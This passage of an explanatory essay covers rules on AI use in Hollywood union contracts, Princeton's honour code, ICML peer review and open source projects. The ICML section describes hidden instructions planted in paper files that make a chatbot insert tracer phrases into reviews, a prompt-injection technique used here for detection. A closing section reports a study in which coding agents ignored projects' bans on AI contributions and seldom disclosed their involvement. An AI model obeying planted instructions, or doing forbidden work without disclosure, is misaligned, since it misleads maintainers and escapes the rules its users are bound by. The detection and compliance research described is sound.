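According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), the employer owns the material it records but needs the performer's consent to use an employment-based replica, and usually has to pay again. The 2023 terms also cover replicas of dead performers. SAG-AFTRA says a producer also needs consent if it prompts an image generator with an actor's name and features and the resulting face has the actor's recognisable eyes or nose.

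But an actor who refuses consent may lose the job. When members asked whether a producer could decline to hire them for refusing, SAG-AFTRA replied, "The short answer is yes." It added that producers had made scanning a condition of employment even before the contract. A star can probably refuse and still get the part, but a background actor who needs a day's pay has much less choice.

### What changed in 2026

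The writers' new contract keeps the 2023 terms and adds one duty. Under the WGA (2026) memorandum, a company must notify the Guild in writing if it sells an unaffiliated firm a licence to train a public AI product on writers' scripts. The Guild can then ask for a meeting, which can cover payment, but cannot block the licence. The clause does not require notice from a company that trains its own model on the same scripts.

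The contract runs until May 2030, a year longer than usual. WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that the negotiators accepted the extra year to get more money for the health fund, a projected $321 million in total. Most of the writers' AI terms date from less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and they will now have to last until 2030.

The actors gained more. The following changes come from the summary of their deal in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026):

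| Use of AI | Under the 2023 contract | Under the 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from the film's own footage, without a scan | Not explicitly covered | Same protection as other employment-based replicas |
| Independently created replica | Consent needed, pay open to negotiation | Pay must at least match the minimum day rate, with residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them |
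| Replica that dubs an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts in July 2027 or later |
| Synthetic performer, who is not a copy of anyone | Producer must notify the union and bargain | Producer must also show "significant additional value" |

Producers also may not use an actor's replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without this rule, studios could have kept filming with replicas of striking actors, and the union would have lost much of its power to enforce the rest of the contract. Another new rule looks weaker because producers need a business reason to ask for a scan but do not automatically have to tell the actor what that reason is.

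The rule on synthetic performers drew the most attention because of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" that a London company introduced in 2025. Producers state that they "do not intend" to cast a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds significant value, even compared with a replica of a real actor. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the two sides did not agree on how to define that value. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, gave as examples a stunt that no human could perform and a character who is artificial in the story.

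Many people had expected the union to demand a "Tilly Tax", under which a producer would pay into a fund whatever a human actor would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap that the tax was unacceptable because studios had no established use of synthetic performers to base it on. Advertisers had already accepted a similar charge. According to DLA Piper (2025), an advertiser that uses a synthetic performer alongside a human lead must pay one and a half session fees, plus pension and health contributions.

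A fixed fee is easier to enforce than a vague standard, but a producer can treat it as a cost of doing business. Crabtree-Ireland thinks vagueness helps the union, because a producer who cannot predict an arbitrator's decision is taking a risk. He also expects bargaining and arbitration to add about a month to the schedule. But the uncertainty will last only until the first few rulings. If arbitrators accept a small saving or a minor visual improvement as "significant additional value", the rule will restrain producers very little.

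About 91% of the actors who voted approved the contract, but turnout was 19%. Union leaders told the Associated Press (2026) that the contract's provisions would keep the use of AI actors to a minimum.

### How a complaint works

US labour law requires companies to bargain with a recognised union over pay and working conditions, and lets the union sue if a company breaks the contract. The contract's terms also protect people who do the same work but never joined the union. This legal support is much stronger than what the Authors Guild's trademark provides, but a Hollywood union cannot stop outsiders from practising the trade, as an early modern guild could.

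A writer who suspects a breach starts by telling the union. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks members to contact the Guild if a company has asked them to use AI or given them AI-generated material. The Guild can raise the matter informally or send the company a formal grievance. If the Guild and the company cannot settle it, an arbitrator from an agreed list decides, and a court can enforce the decision.

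An award will deter breaches only if it costs the company more than it gained from the breach. Suppose the company in the earlier example hides the chatbot's role and pays only the rewrite fee, with a 50% chance that the writer finds out. If the arbitrator just orders it to pay the missing $60,000, the expected penalty is $30,000, so the company still gains $30,000 on average. The actors' 2026 contract partly deals with this problem. If a producer breaks the rules on synthetic performers, the union can seek damages beyond what a human actor would have earned.

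There appear to be no published arbitration rulings on the AI terms in either union's film and television contract. In May 2025, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the federal labour board over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the video game *Fortnite*. The family of James Earl Jones, the original actor, had approved the voice, but the union objected that the company had not bargained over replacing the work of other actors. There appears to be no published ruling on that charge.

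The clearest result so far comes from journalism. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that the news organisation POLITICO had broken two AI provisions in a contract covering about 260 journalists. According to NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse*, managers had introduced AI tools without the required 60 days' notice and used them without human oversight. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* adds that the contract required the company to bargain in good faith before introducing tools that would materially affect jobs. The ruling does not bind an arbitrator in Hollywood, but it shows that a union can enforce a duty to give notice. The breach was fairly easy to detect because the journalists could see the tools in use.

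### Limits on members

The unions' rules mostly restrain employers. The WGA doesn't forbid its members to use chatbots, but it warns them that chatbots make mistakes and may train on uploaded scripts. A writer who uses ChatGPT without permission breaks a rule that protects the company, so the company is the one with a reason to complain.

Unions can fine, suspend or expel members who break union rules. In 2025 it emerged that the WGA had expelled the South Korean director Park Chan-wook for writing during the 2023 strike, which he denied doing. There seems to be no public report of either union punishing anyone for using AI. Leaving is also easier than it looks, because a member who objects to union discipline can resign and keep working under the contract for a reduced fee.

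### Is anyone hiding AI use?

Many breaches of the AI terms would be hard to detect. A producer could ask a chatbot for a plot, retype it and present it to the writer as a colleague's idea. A writer could generate a scene at home and submit it without asking for consent. Neither union has published an estimate of how often this happens.

The Guild has some ways of finding out whether companies are breaking the rules. According to its magazine, Written By, the Guild has met every major studio individually about AI, as the 2023 contract allows. But a company breaking the rules would be unlikely to admit it in such a meeting. The Guild also has a committee that collects members' experiences with AI.

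Breaches of the actors' rules should be easier to spot. Leading actors would recognise their own faces on screen, and a crew would notice if the star never turned up. A background actor would find it harder to spot an unauthorised copy of themselves in a crowd of thousands.

Some uses of AI become public, usually because someone involved mentions them. In January 2025 the editor of *The Brutalist* told an interviewer that the film-makers had used AI to improve the lead actors' Hungarian pronunciation. The actors had recorded their voices for the software, and the director said the performances were their own. This is not evidence of a breach of union rules, but most viewers would not have known about the software if the editor had said nothing.

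### The musicians' strike against records

American musicians went further in 1942 and refused to make records. Sound films had already put thousands of cinema musicians out of work, and radio stations and venues with jukeboxes were playing records when they might have hired bands. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, argued that musicians were the only workers who built the machine that destroyed their jobs, whereas the iceman had not invented the refrigerator. Actors who agree to be scanned could make a similar argument, since studios could use the scans to replace them.

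The ban began on 1 August 1942. Members could still play at concerts, on live radio and for film soundtracks, and the union later let them record "V-Discs" for the armed forces. Most singers did not belong to the union, so record companies replaced bands with choirs, as Columbia did for Frank Sinatra. They also released recordings they had stockpiled before the ban and reissued old ones.

Almost all well-known bands complied with the ban. They could not sell a new record under their own names without revealing the breach, and the union controlled most of their other work. The government could not end the ban. The courts dismissed a Justice Department lawsuit because it concerned a labour dispute, and in 1944 Petrillo refused President Roosevelt's personal request to end it.

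Decca settled in September 1943, but RCA Victor and Columbia did not settle until November 1944. The companies agreed to pay the union a royalty on each record, from a quarter of a cent on the cheapest to a few cents on expensive ones. The money went into a fund that paid musicians to play free public concerts. The union had stopped trying to block the technology and accepted a share of the proceeds instead, an arrangement much like the Tilly Tax.

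Congress responded by limiting the union's power. A 1946 law restricted its ability to make broadcasters hire musicians they did not need. In 1947 the Taft–Hartley Act outlawed funds that a union alone controlled, which led to a second recording ban for most of 1948. That ban ended when both sides agreed to let an independent trustee run the fund.

The fund paid for many concerts, but it did not bring back regular jobs. Radio stations relied increasingly on disc jockeys, and singers displaced the big bands as the main attraction. The ban may have hastened the singers' rise by giving them two years with little competition from new band records. But the bands also suffered from a wartime tax on nightclubs, high travel costs, changing tastes and, soon afterwards, television. Nearly all musicians obeyed the ban, but that could not make the public prefer live bands to records.

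### Would the work go elsewhere?

The studios argue more broadly that strict limits would only move the work elsewhere. If union productions cannot use a cheap technology, non-union producers and foreign companies will, and their films will compete for the same viewers. In 1937 Petrillo, then head of the musicians' union's Chicago branch, barred its members from making records, and the companies recorded in other cities instead. Basel had gained from Germany's bans on the ribbon loom in much the same way.

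The unions say that every major studio has signed the same terms, so none of them can undercut the others. SAG-AFTRA also forbids its members to work anywhere in the world for producers who have not signed a union contract. A producer who wants to avoid the AI rules therefore has to do without most famous American actors. Studios have another reason to keep people involved, since US copyright does not protect material that AI generates on its own.

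This answer works for a film that needs a star, but not for a cartoon or a cheap serial that needs no union members. As AI-generated video improves, more productions will not need them.

Either side's prediction is difficult to test. The WGA acknowledges that an industry contraction has reduced writing jobs, but streaming companies' spending cuts and other countries' generous tax breaks could explain much of that loss. The AI rules are unlikely to have caused much of the decline so far, because they let studios use AI for most purposes if they pay the people involved.

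## Promises not to use AI at Princeton and in peer review

A Hollywood union can take a producer to arbitration for breaking its AI rules, but Princeton University relied on students to report one another for cheating in exams, and from 1893 it kept supervisors out. In May 2026 its faculty voted to allow supervisors, after a dean argued that AI had made cheating easier to do and harder to spot. In March 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) announced that 506 researchers had broken a promise not to use AI when reviewing papers. ICML caught them with a trap hidden in the papers, so it did not need informers.

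### How the honour code worked

Princeton's honor code required students to sign a pledge on every exam that they had not broken the code, and to report anyone they suspected of breaking it. According to *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026), the faculty took the duty to report to mean that students would supervise exams, and so barred its own members from doing so. A committee of students investigated the reports and decided who was guilty.

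The students' committee dealt only with in-class exams. Essays, problem sets and take-home exams went to a separate committee of staff and students.

The penalties were heavy, but few students faced them. In 1996 a first offence meant suspension for one to three years and a second meant expulsion, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Commitment to Honor Code Tenets Shaky* (1996). Princeton's Honor Committee (2019) counted 118 reports over the five academic years from 2014 to 2019, which led to 38 hearings and 24 findings of responsibility, or about five findings a year. In the compliance condition, the penalty S was therefore large, but the probability p was small unless hardly anyone cheated.

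### Why students did not report one another

Michael Gordin, the dean who proposed the change, blamed AI and social media. Students could now get answers from an AI program on a small device, and their neighbours were much less likely to notice. Those who did notice were afraid to report it because classmates might shame them on social media or publish their personal details. Many of the reports that still arrived were anonymous, which made them hard to follow up.

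The Daily Princetonian, the student newspaper, surveys final-year students every spring. In 2025, 44.6% said they knew of a breach and had chosen not to report it, according to WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*. AACRAO, an association of university registrars, noted that only 0.4% had reported anyone. That is about two of the 501 respondents.

Students were reluctant to report one another long before chatbots or social media. In a 1996 poll of 2,002 Princeton students, 60% said they would not report a close friend they saw cheating in an exam, although 62% would report someone they did not know well. About 7% had seen someone cheat and not reported it. One student who had reported a suspected cheat told the newspaper that an administrator's questions made her feel as if she were on trial. The accused student won on appeal.

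Severe penalties may have made this worse, since a witness has to be willing to make a classmate miss a year or more of university. At the University of Virginia, expulsion was long the only penalty. In 1971, the expulsion of a student for stealing cans of Coke from an open vending machine caused controversy. In 2023, the students changed the code so that people who admit guilt can take two semesters away or propose another way to make amends.

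Farmers in Castellón reported water thieves to protect their own supply, but a Princeton student who reported a cheater gained very little and had to watch for cheating while taking the same exam.

### Did AI break the code?

The newspaper's surveys offer a rough test, because they began before ChatGPT was released in November 2022:

| Graduating class | Response rate | Admitted cheating | Knew of a breach and stayed silent | Reported someone | Used AI where it was banned |
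|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 36% | – | – | – |
| 2023 | – | About 25% | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 41.1% | 28.8% | 42% | None | 15.2% |
| 2025 | 38.3% | About 30% | 44.6% | 0.4% | 25% of arts and science students, 37% of engineers |
| 2026 | 31.9% | 24.8% | 46.8% | Under 1% | 27% of arts and science students, 46% of engineers |

The 2022 figure comes from The Daily Princetonian's *Surveys*, and the 2026 figures come from its *Academics* (2026). The 2023 figure is based on the assumption that The Daily Princetonian meant percentage points when it described the Class of 2024 as "3.4 percent more" likely to admit cheating. The 2025 figure for cheating comes from Shibu's *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years* (2026).

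The survey figures don't show the rise from earlier to later classes that a wave of cheating caused by AI should have produced. The highest figure comes from the Class of 2022, which answered the survey seven months before ChatGPT was released, and the lowest comes from the Class of 2026, which had ChatGPT for all but its first few months at university.

Remote exams may have contributed to cheating in the Class of 2022, but they cannot explain why a larger share of that class admitted cheating than of the Class of 2023, since both classes had them. The pandemic sent the Class of 2022 home in spring 2020, and it spent most of the following year online, where nobody could watch anyone take an exam. The Class of 2023 also had one year cut short and another largely virtual, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Commencement 2023* (2023), yet only about 25% of it admitted cheating.

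Much of the variation may be noise. About two thirds of the Class of 2026 did not answer the survey, and Wadsworth (2026) states in *About* that the newspaper did not adjust for who responded. The fall from about 30% to 24.8% amounts to roughly 25 of the 476 respondents.

Some students also seem not to regard banned AI use as cheating. In 2026, 27% of arts and science students and 46% of engineers admitted using AI where it was banned. Both figures exceed the 24.8% of the whole class who admitted cheating, so some respondents must have admitted banned AI use but not cheating. The share of students who admit cheating could therefore fall even if more of them cheat.

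These surveys also asked about assignments, whereas supervisors affect only exams. The committee's own cases are more relevant. *What's Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?* (Cipriano, 2025) reports that the committee found seven students responsible for using unauthorised material in exams between 2015 and 2020, and 14 between 2020 and 2025. In September 2026, The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) described a further increase in cases involving AI. The numbers are small, though, and students also had more exams to cheat in, because professors worried about AI had replaced take-home exams with in-class ones.

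Honour code violations rose more sharply at Williams College, in Massachusetts. The Williams Record reported 55 in one autumn term, mainly because of AI, compared with 25 in each of the two previous academic years. But the college had recently changed the committee that handles violations, so stricter enforcement may account for part of the increase.

There is little evidence that AI made more Princeton students cheat, but good reason to think it weakened the code by making breaches harder to see and damaging students' trust in one another. Several told Cipriano that they had to choose between using AI illicitly and falling behind. People who comply only if others do will not keep complying for long when faced with that choice, even if they are wrong about how many others cheat. But peer reporting was already failing in 2024, when only 15.2% of respondents admitted using ChatGPT against the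 rules and none had reported anybody.

### Do honour codes reduce cheating?

The best-known evidence for honour codes comes from surveys that Donald McCabe and colleagues ran in the 1990s. Serious cheating on tests was typically a third to a half less common at American colleges with honour codes than at those without. But many of the colleges with codes were small and selective, which could explain some of the difference. Students who had signed a code may also have been less willing to admit breaking it.

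McCabe and Linda Treviño reported in *Academic Dishonesty* (1993) that students' cheating was most strongly related to how much they thought their peers cheated. This fits Ostrom's argument that most people comply only if others do.

The pledge has a smaller effect in experiments, which can test it separately from the college. Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2015) measured cheating directly among 632 students taking online exams in India and more than 2,000 people doing paid tasks online. An honour code made only a small difference, which could have been due to chance. A stern warning about the consequences of cheating cut cheating by about half.

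The wording of a pledge also affects how well it works. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) had more than 21,000 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they could make money by evading tax. Ten of the 21 honesty oaths they tested raised compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, while the other 11 had no clear effect. A good pledge is therefore worth having, since it takes almost no effort or money, but by itself it is unlikely to stop people who are strongly tempted to break it.

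### Supervisors return

Princeton's faculty voted on 11 May 2026, with one vote against, to supervise in-class exams (Bonette, 2026, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*). Since 1 July, teaching staff have had to be present at these exams. They don't intervene, but they report anything suspicious to the student committee and give evidence if asked. Students still sign the pledge and judge the cases, so the university has replaced only the code's method of detecting cheating, which was failing.

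In a poll of 806 students, 50.1% favoured supervision and 44.9% opposed it. Randy Evans, who graduated in 1969, objected in a comment on Bonette's article that the change implies "we expect Princeton students to cheat". He has a point, because people who feel distrusted may see less reason to be honest. In the compliance condition, raising p could lower R. It is too early to know whether this has happened at Princeton.

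Stanford University moved more cautiously. It had also banned supervising exams and expected students to report one another, but it began a trial of supervision in 2024. Stanford's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026) records a unanimous vote in April to permit supervised exams across the university. Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, who helped lead the trial, said the old system put an "unsustainable moral burden" on students, who had to cheat to keep up or report their peers. Since September, instructors have been allowed, but not required, to supervise exams.

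### The hidden phrases in ICML's papers

Peer reviewers work unsupervised. They read other researchers' papers at home, usually without pay, and recommend whether a conference should accept them. ICML received 24,661 papers in 2026, almost four times as many as in 2023, and needed nearly 18,000 reviewers. A tired reviewer can now ask a chatbot to write the whole review.

The ICML conference banned AI in reviewing in 2025. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the organisers surveyed past reviewers that November, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use AI. The organisers therefore offered two rules for 2026. The conservative rule prohibited AI except for incidental uses such as a spelling checker. The permissive rule let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish their own prose,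 but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

Authors could insist that only reviewers under the ban read their paper, if they also accepted the ban for their own reviewing. Reviewers chose too, and half said they would accept either rule. Nobody who strongly preferred to use AI was placed under the ban, so everyone who broke it had chosen it or agreed to it. That is much clearer consent than a Princeton student gives by enrolling.

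*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked. They drew up a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. In the paper's file, they then hid an instruction to include both phrases in any review, which a chatbot would see but a human reader would not. If both phrases turned up, someone had almost certainly given the file to a chatbot.

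An honest reviewer could use both phrases by coincidence, but the chance of the organisers picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the test would wrongly flag even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it. This is far stronger evidence than an AI detector's score, and stronger than the statistics chess officials use, because it doesn't depend on how people normally write.

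The test caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. The organisers deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had failed. Each ICML submission must have one of its authors nominated as a reviewer, and 398 of those caught were serving in that role. As its main sanction, the conference rejected all 497 papers they represented.

That is a severe penalty in a field where careers depend on such papers. ICML accepted about 27% of submissions, so if these papers were of average quality, about 130 would otherwise have been accepted. The penalty also hurt co-authors who had done nothing wrong. A defender could reply that this gives co-authors a reason to monitor one another, although they usually can't see how a colleague writes a review.

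### How many reviewers broke the promise?

The organisers stressed that their count was a minimum. The trap could detect only reviewers who pasted a chatbot's output into a review, not those who asked a chatbot to explain a paper, which the ban also covered. Chatbots also sometimes failed to follow the hidden instruction, though in tests before the deadline most models followed it more than 80% of the time.

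Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, later estimated the true level in two other ways. They sent an anonymous survey to everyone who had taken part, except those already caught, and ran a sample of reviews through the detector Pangram. About 63% of reviewers were under the ban, or roughly 11,000 people, which makes it possible to turn ICML's count into a rate:

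| Evidence on reviewers under the ban | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases, by review | 1.5% of about 53,000 reviews | Misses most ways of using AI |
| Hidden phrases, by reviewer | About 4.6% of roughly 11,000 reviewers | Same |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of 732 reviewers admitted using AI | Some may have denied it, and few people responded |
| Pangram, on papers under the ban | 48% of reviews not classed as fully human-written | May flag honest reviews, including lightly edited ones |

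The survey probably gives the best single figure, though it is more likely to be too low than too high, because people have little reason to confess falsely. Detectors tend to overcount. Kim and colleagues cite research in which detectors often classed human reviews as AI-written when a chatbot had only polished them. Polishing also broke the ban, but it is a less serious breach than letting a chatbot judge the paper.

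These figures also allow a rough estimate of p. If 22.5% of the reviewers the trap missed had used AI, that would be about 2,360 people. Adding the 506 who were caught gives almost 2,900 rule-breakers, or 26% of everyone under the ban, so the trap would have caught about one in six of them. For comparison, Princeton's committee found about five students a year responsible for any violation.

About three quarters of reviewers seem to have kept the promise, many because it was a rule. Of those who explained why they had not used AI, 62% mentioned the policy. Reviewers who broke the promise often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed.

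A clearer boundary did not ensure compliance by itself, however. Under the permissive rule, which listed what reviewers could and could not do, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking AI to suggest questions or identify a paper's weaknesses. A reviewer who already has the paper open in a chatbot can break the rule by typing one more question.

### Did the ban make any difference?

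ICML also ran an experiment that gives unusually good evidence on whether a community norm changes behaviour. The organisers took 1,920 reviewers who would accept either rule and randomly assigned them to the ban on AI use or the permissive rule. Pangram classed 48% of the sampled reviews from those under the ban as fully human-written, compared with 35% from those under the permissive rule. Because the assignment was random, the ban must have caused most of that 13-point gap. It reduced AI use substantially but did not come close to ending it.

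Reviewers who had asked for the ban also seemed to comply more often, with 59% of their reviews looking fully human-written, compared with 47% among reviewers who would have accepted either rule and were assigned the ban. The optional ban seems to have attracted committed reviewers, much as Iannaccone's strict churches attract committed members, so compliance would probably have been worse if ICML had imposed the ban on everybody, as it did in 2025.

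The ban on AI had almost no effect on papers' scores or acceptance rates. In a second part of the experiment, the organisers took 16,877 papers whose authors allowed AI and moved a random tenth of them to reviewers under the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it moved and 26.5% of the rest, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer, and the senior researchers who oversaw the process rated them very slightly better.

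The equal acceptance rates weaken the argument that authors need a ban to get a fair decision. But many reviewers under the ban used AI anyway, and some under the permissive rule did not, so the experiment understates the effect of AI itself. Equal rates also don't show whether the right papers were accepted. Some authors object to AI reviews for reasons unrelated to acceptance rates. They may not want their unpublished work in a company's chatbot, or they may feel that a colleague owes them a reading. Authors insisted on the ban for 29% of papers.

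### ICLR's disclosure rule

In 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine-learning conference, instead let authors and reviewers use AI as long as they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The duty covered even cosmetic use, according to Kim and colleagues.

Like the Austrian publishers' model contract, the rule depended on people being honest. After complaints about AI-written papers and reviews, ICLR announced that it would reject papers whose authors had used AI extensively without saying so. It would use detectors only to decide which papers and reviews to examine more closely, and would act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. Reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own submissions rejected.

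In practice, ICLR punishes bad work more than secrecy. This is easier to enforce and fairer to people whom a detector wrongly flags, but a careful reviewer who hides competent AI use is unlikely to be punished. An analysis using Pangram, *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, estimated that AI wrote 21% of the conference's reviews in full. Those reviews did not necessarily break the rule, because the reviewers may have disclosed their AI use. There seems to be no published count of how many disclosed it.

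### The cost of admitting it

Many people hide their AI use even when nobody has banned it. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which more than half of employees said they had concealed using AI and presented its output as their own.

Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll ran four experiments with more than 4,400 people for their 2025 paper, *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. Participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got help from other sources or none at all. People also expected this judgement and were less willing to tell a manager that they had used AI. The penalty was smaller when AI was clearly useful for the job and when evaluators often used AI themselves.

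People who use AI can be judged less competent even when their work is no worse. Oguz Acar and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to assess the same piece of code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average.

In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found a similar pattern across 13 experiments on trust. For example, students trusted a professor about 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. But people who used AI lost even more trust if someone else exposed them than if they admitted it themselves.

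That last result might seem to favour honesty, but it depends on the chance of exposure. Let D be what a person loses by admitting AI use, E what they lose if someone exposes them, and p the chance of exposure. Leaving conscience aside, admitting it pays only if

D < p × E

At ICML's one-in-six detection rate, the consequences of being caught would have to be more than six times as bad as those of admitting AI use for people to be better off admitting it. A conference can make them that bad by rejecting a paper. An office or a writers' group whose members can only think less of someone probably can't, and would do better to make admission less damaging. Kim and colleagues suggest a standard form on which reviewers list how they used AI, so that disclosure becomes routine and carries less stigma.

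## Open source projects and Wikipedia

ICML could punish reviewers by rejecting their own papers, but an open source project has few ways to punish a stranger who sends it code. Anyone may read, copy and change open source software. On GitHub, the largest site that hosts it, outsiders propose changes by sending "pull requests", and the project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which to accept. Wikipedia is even more open, since most edits appear immediately and other volunteers check them afterwards. Open source projects and Wikipedia have restricted AI largely to protect the time of the people who check contributions.

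### Cheap to write, slow to check

AI has made contributions much easier to produce but not much easier to review. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, who said that AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". At Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, a member of the technical committee submitted 19,000 lines generated with the coding agent Claude Code. More than 80 developers then petitioned the project to ban AI-assisted contributions.

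Suppose a maintainer has time to review ten submissions a week (the numbers are invented). Before AI, ten arrive and five are good, so the project gains five. With AI, 40 arrive and ten are good. If the maintainer can't tell which are good without reviewing them, the ten they review will include only two or three good ones. The project then gains about half as many as before, even though AI has doubled the number of good submissions.

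In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) explain why serious newcomers to open source projects no longer stand out. Writing a plausible change used to take effort, so a newcomer who sent one was probably serious and worth helping, even if the code was poor. A chatbot can now write the code, the explanation and the replies to the reviewer's questions.

Automated tests can expose faulty code, but a maintainer may spend hours trying to reproduce a reported bug before concluding that it never existed. NumPy, SciPy and several other projects therefore accept AI-written code if the contributor discloses it, but prohibit AI-written bug reports.

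### What 281 policies say

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but...*, examined how many of these rules allow AI and on what conditions. They searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub and found AI policies in 245, or about 12%. They added 36 policies from well-known projects and organisations, such as the Zig programming language, and classified all 281 by hand. When two of the researchers independently classified the same 30 policies, they agreed 90% of the time.

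| What the policy says | Share of the 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code | 14.9% |
| Forbids AI in any contribution | 5.3% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires people to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| States that disclosure is not required | 4.6% |
| Forbids AI in comments and discussions | 27.8% |
| Permits or encourages AI in comments and discussions | 14.6% |

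Most of these projects accept AI-generated code if a person understands it and can discuss it with the maintainers. Their disclosure rules are less consistent. Some apply only to "significant" use without defining the word. RustPython requires a particular label in the record of each change and forbids another that many coding agents add automatically, so a contributor who follows one project's rule may break another's.

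The percentages describe only projects that have a policy, and they depend a good deal on which projects are chosen. Robles and German also used a volunteer-compiled list of policies, on which 36% of projects banned AI. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study, found that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI and 22% discouraged it. Hora and colleagues see no move towards restriction since then. But the later study covered more projects and used different categories, so the rise from 78% to 83.3% doesn't show that individual projects have relaxed their rules.

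### Closing submissions and naming offenders

Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures in these policies against "AI slop", meaning poor AI-generated work produced in bulk. The most common was closing the pull request with little or no review (91 cases), followed by banning the user (39) and excluding AI agents that work without supervision (26). Some projects increase the penalty for repeat offenders, as the irrigators Ostrom studied did. Oxc, a set of JavaScript tools, closes a poor AI submission immediately and bans people who keep sending them.

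Three projects publicly denounce offenders. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, keeps a public list of people who have sent it AI slop. The list blocks their future contributions and helps other projects avoid them, much as Amish districts tell one another whom they have shunned. PocketBase, a database program, went further and stopped accepting pull requests from anyone who was not already a collaborator.

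In the compliance condition, S is small for a stranger who can open another account, but larger for a developer whose name employers recognise. Many of these sanctions, like those at ICLR, apply to bad work rather than to AI use itself.

### How the rules have changed

Hora and colleagues also traced the history of 92 standalone AI policy files from the 10,000 most popular projects. Maintainers had created 84 of the files in 2026 and had already revised 51% of the 92. Only 31 of the 196 recorded changes came with a clear reason. Eight of these tightened quality controls. For example, one project began to require proof that AI-assisted changes worked. Seven concerned disclosure, and only three restricted AI use further.

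Other projects also appear to be tightening their rules. In July 2026 the developers of the game engine Godot decided to allow only human-authored code, according to *Slay the Spire 2 engine creators will allow only 'human-authored' code* (Barovic, 2026). In August the search engine Meilisearch had a policy asking contributors to disclose AI use. By 11 November, Open Source Says No, a website that lists bans, was quoting a Meilisearch rule against any AI-generated content from outside contributors.

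NetBox, a program for documenting computer networks, instead removed its ban on AI-generated pull requests and added guidance for coding agents. These policies are too new to show whether restricting or allowing AI will prevail, and maintainers may be revising them often in the first year just because they are still learning.

### Do contributors follow the rules?

Nobody knows what share of contributors comply with these policies. Hora and colleagues examined the content of the rules and left compliance to future research. They summarise a study of 385 policies by Yunqi Chen and colleagues, who found more disclosure of AI use in projects that adopted a policy. That is evidence of changed behaviour, but calculating a compliance rate would also require a count of the people who used AI and did not disclose it.

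Some contributors may break a rule without seeing it because they leave the work to a coding agent. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents real tasks from 49 projects with AI policies. When the software did not load the relevant file automatically, the agents opened it in only 12 of 347 runs. No agent declined the work in 118 runs on projects that banned AI contributions. When the text of the ban was added to their instructions, the agents refused in only 3 of 116 runs.

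Disclosure was easier to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its involvement in 37% of runs without help and in 77% when its instructions quoted the rule. Newer models have since replaced all four tested models, and the experiment had no human contributors who might have read the policy themselves. Still, the results suggest that a project should not rely on an agent to tell its user about a ban.

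### Which bans would survive better AI?

Robles and German examined the reasons behind the rules in 209 projects, which they chose for variety rather than as a representative sample. Forty-two of the projects banned AI. The last column of this table is a judgement about what would weaken each reason:

| Main reason for the ban | Projects | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, and the work that poor code creates | 18 | More reliable code, or cheaper checking |
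| Uncertainty over copyright | 16 | Court rulings, new laws, or models trained only on licensed code |
| Ethics | 8 | Changes in how companies train and power their models |

The 18 bans based on quality look the most likely to be dropped, since coding models are improving quickly. Better models would not resolve the copyright question, because a model that writes excellent code can still reproduce a passage that someone else owns. The ethical objections are even more durable, because some projects object to training on people's work without consent, and a more capable model trained the same way would be no more acceptable to them.

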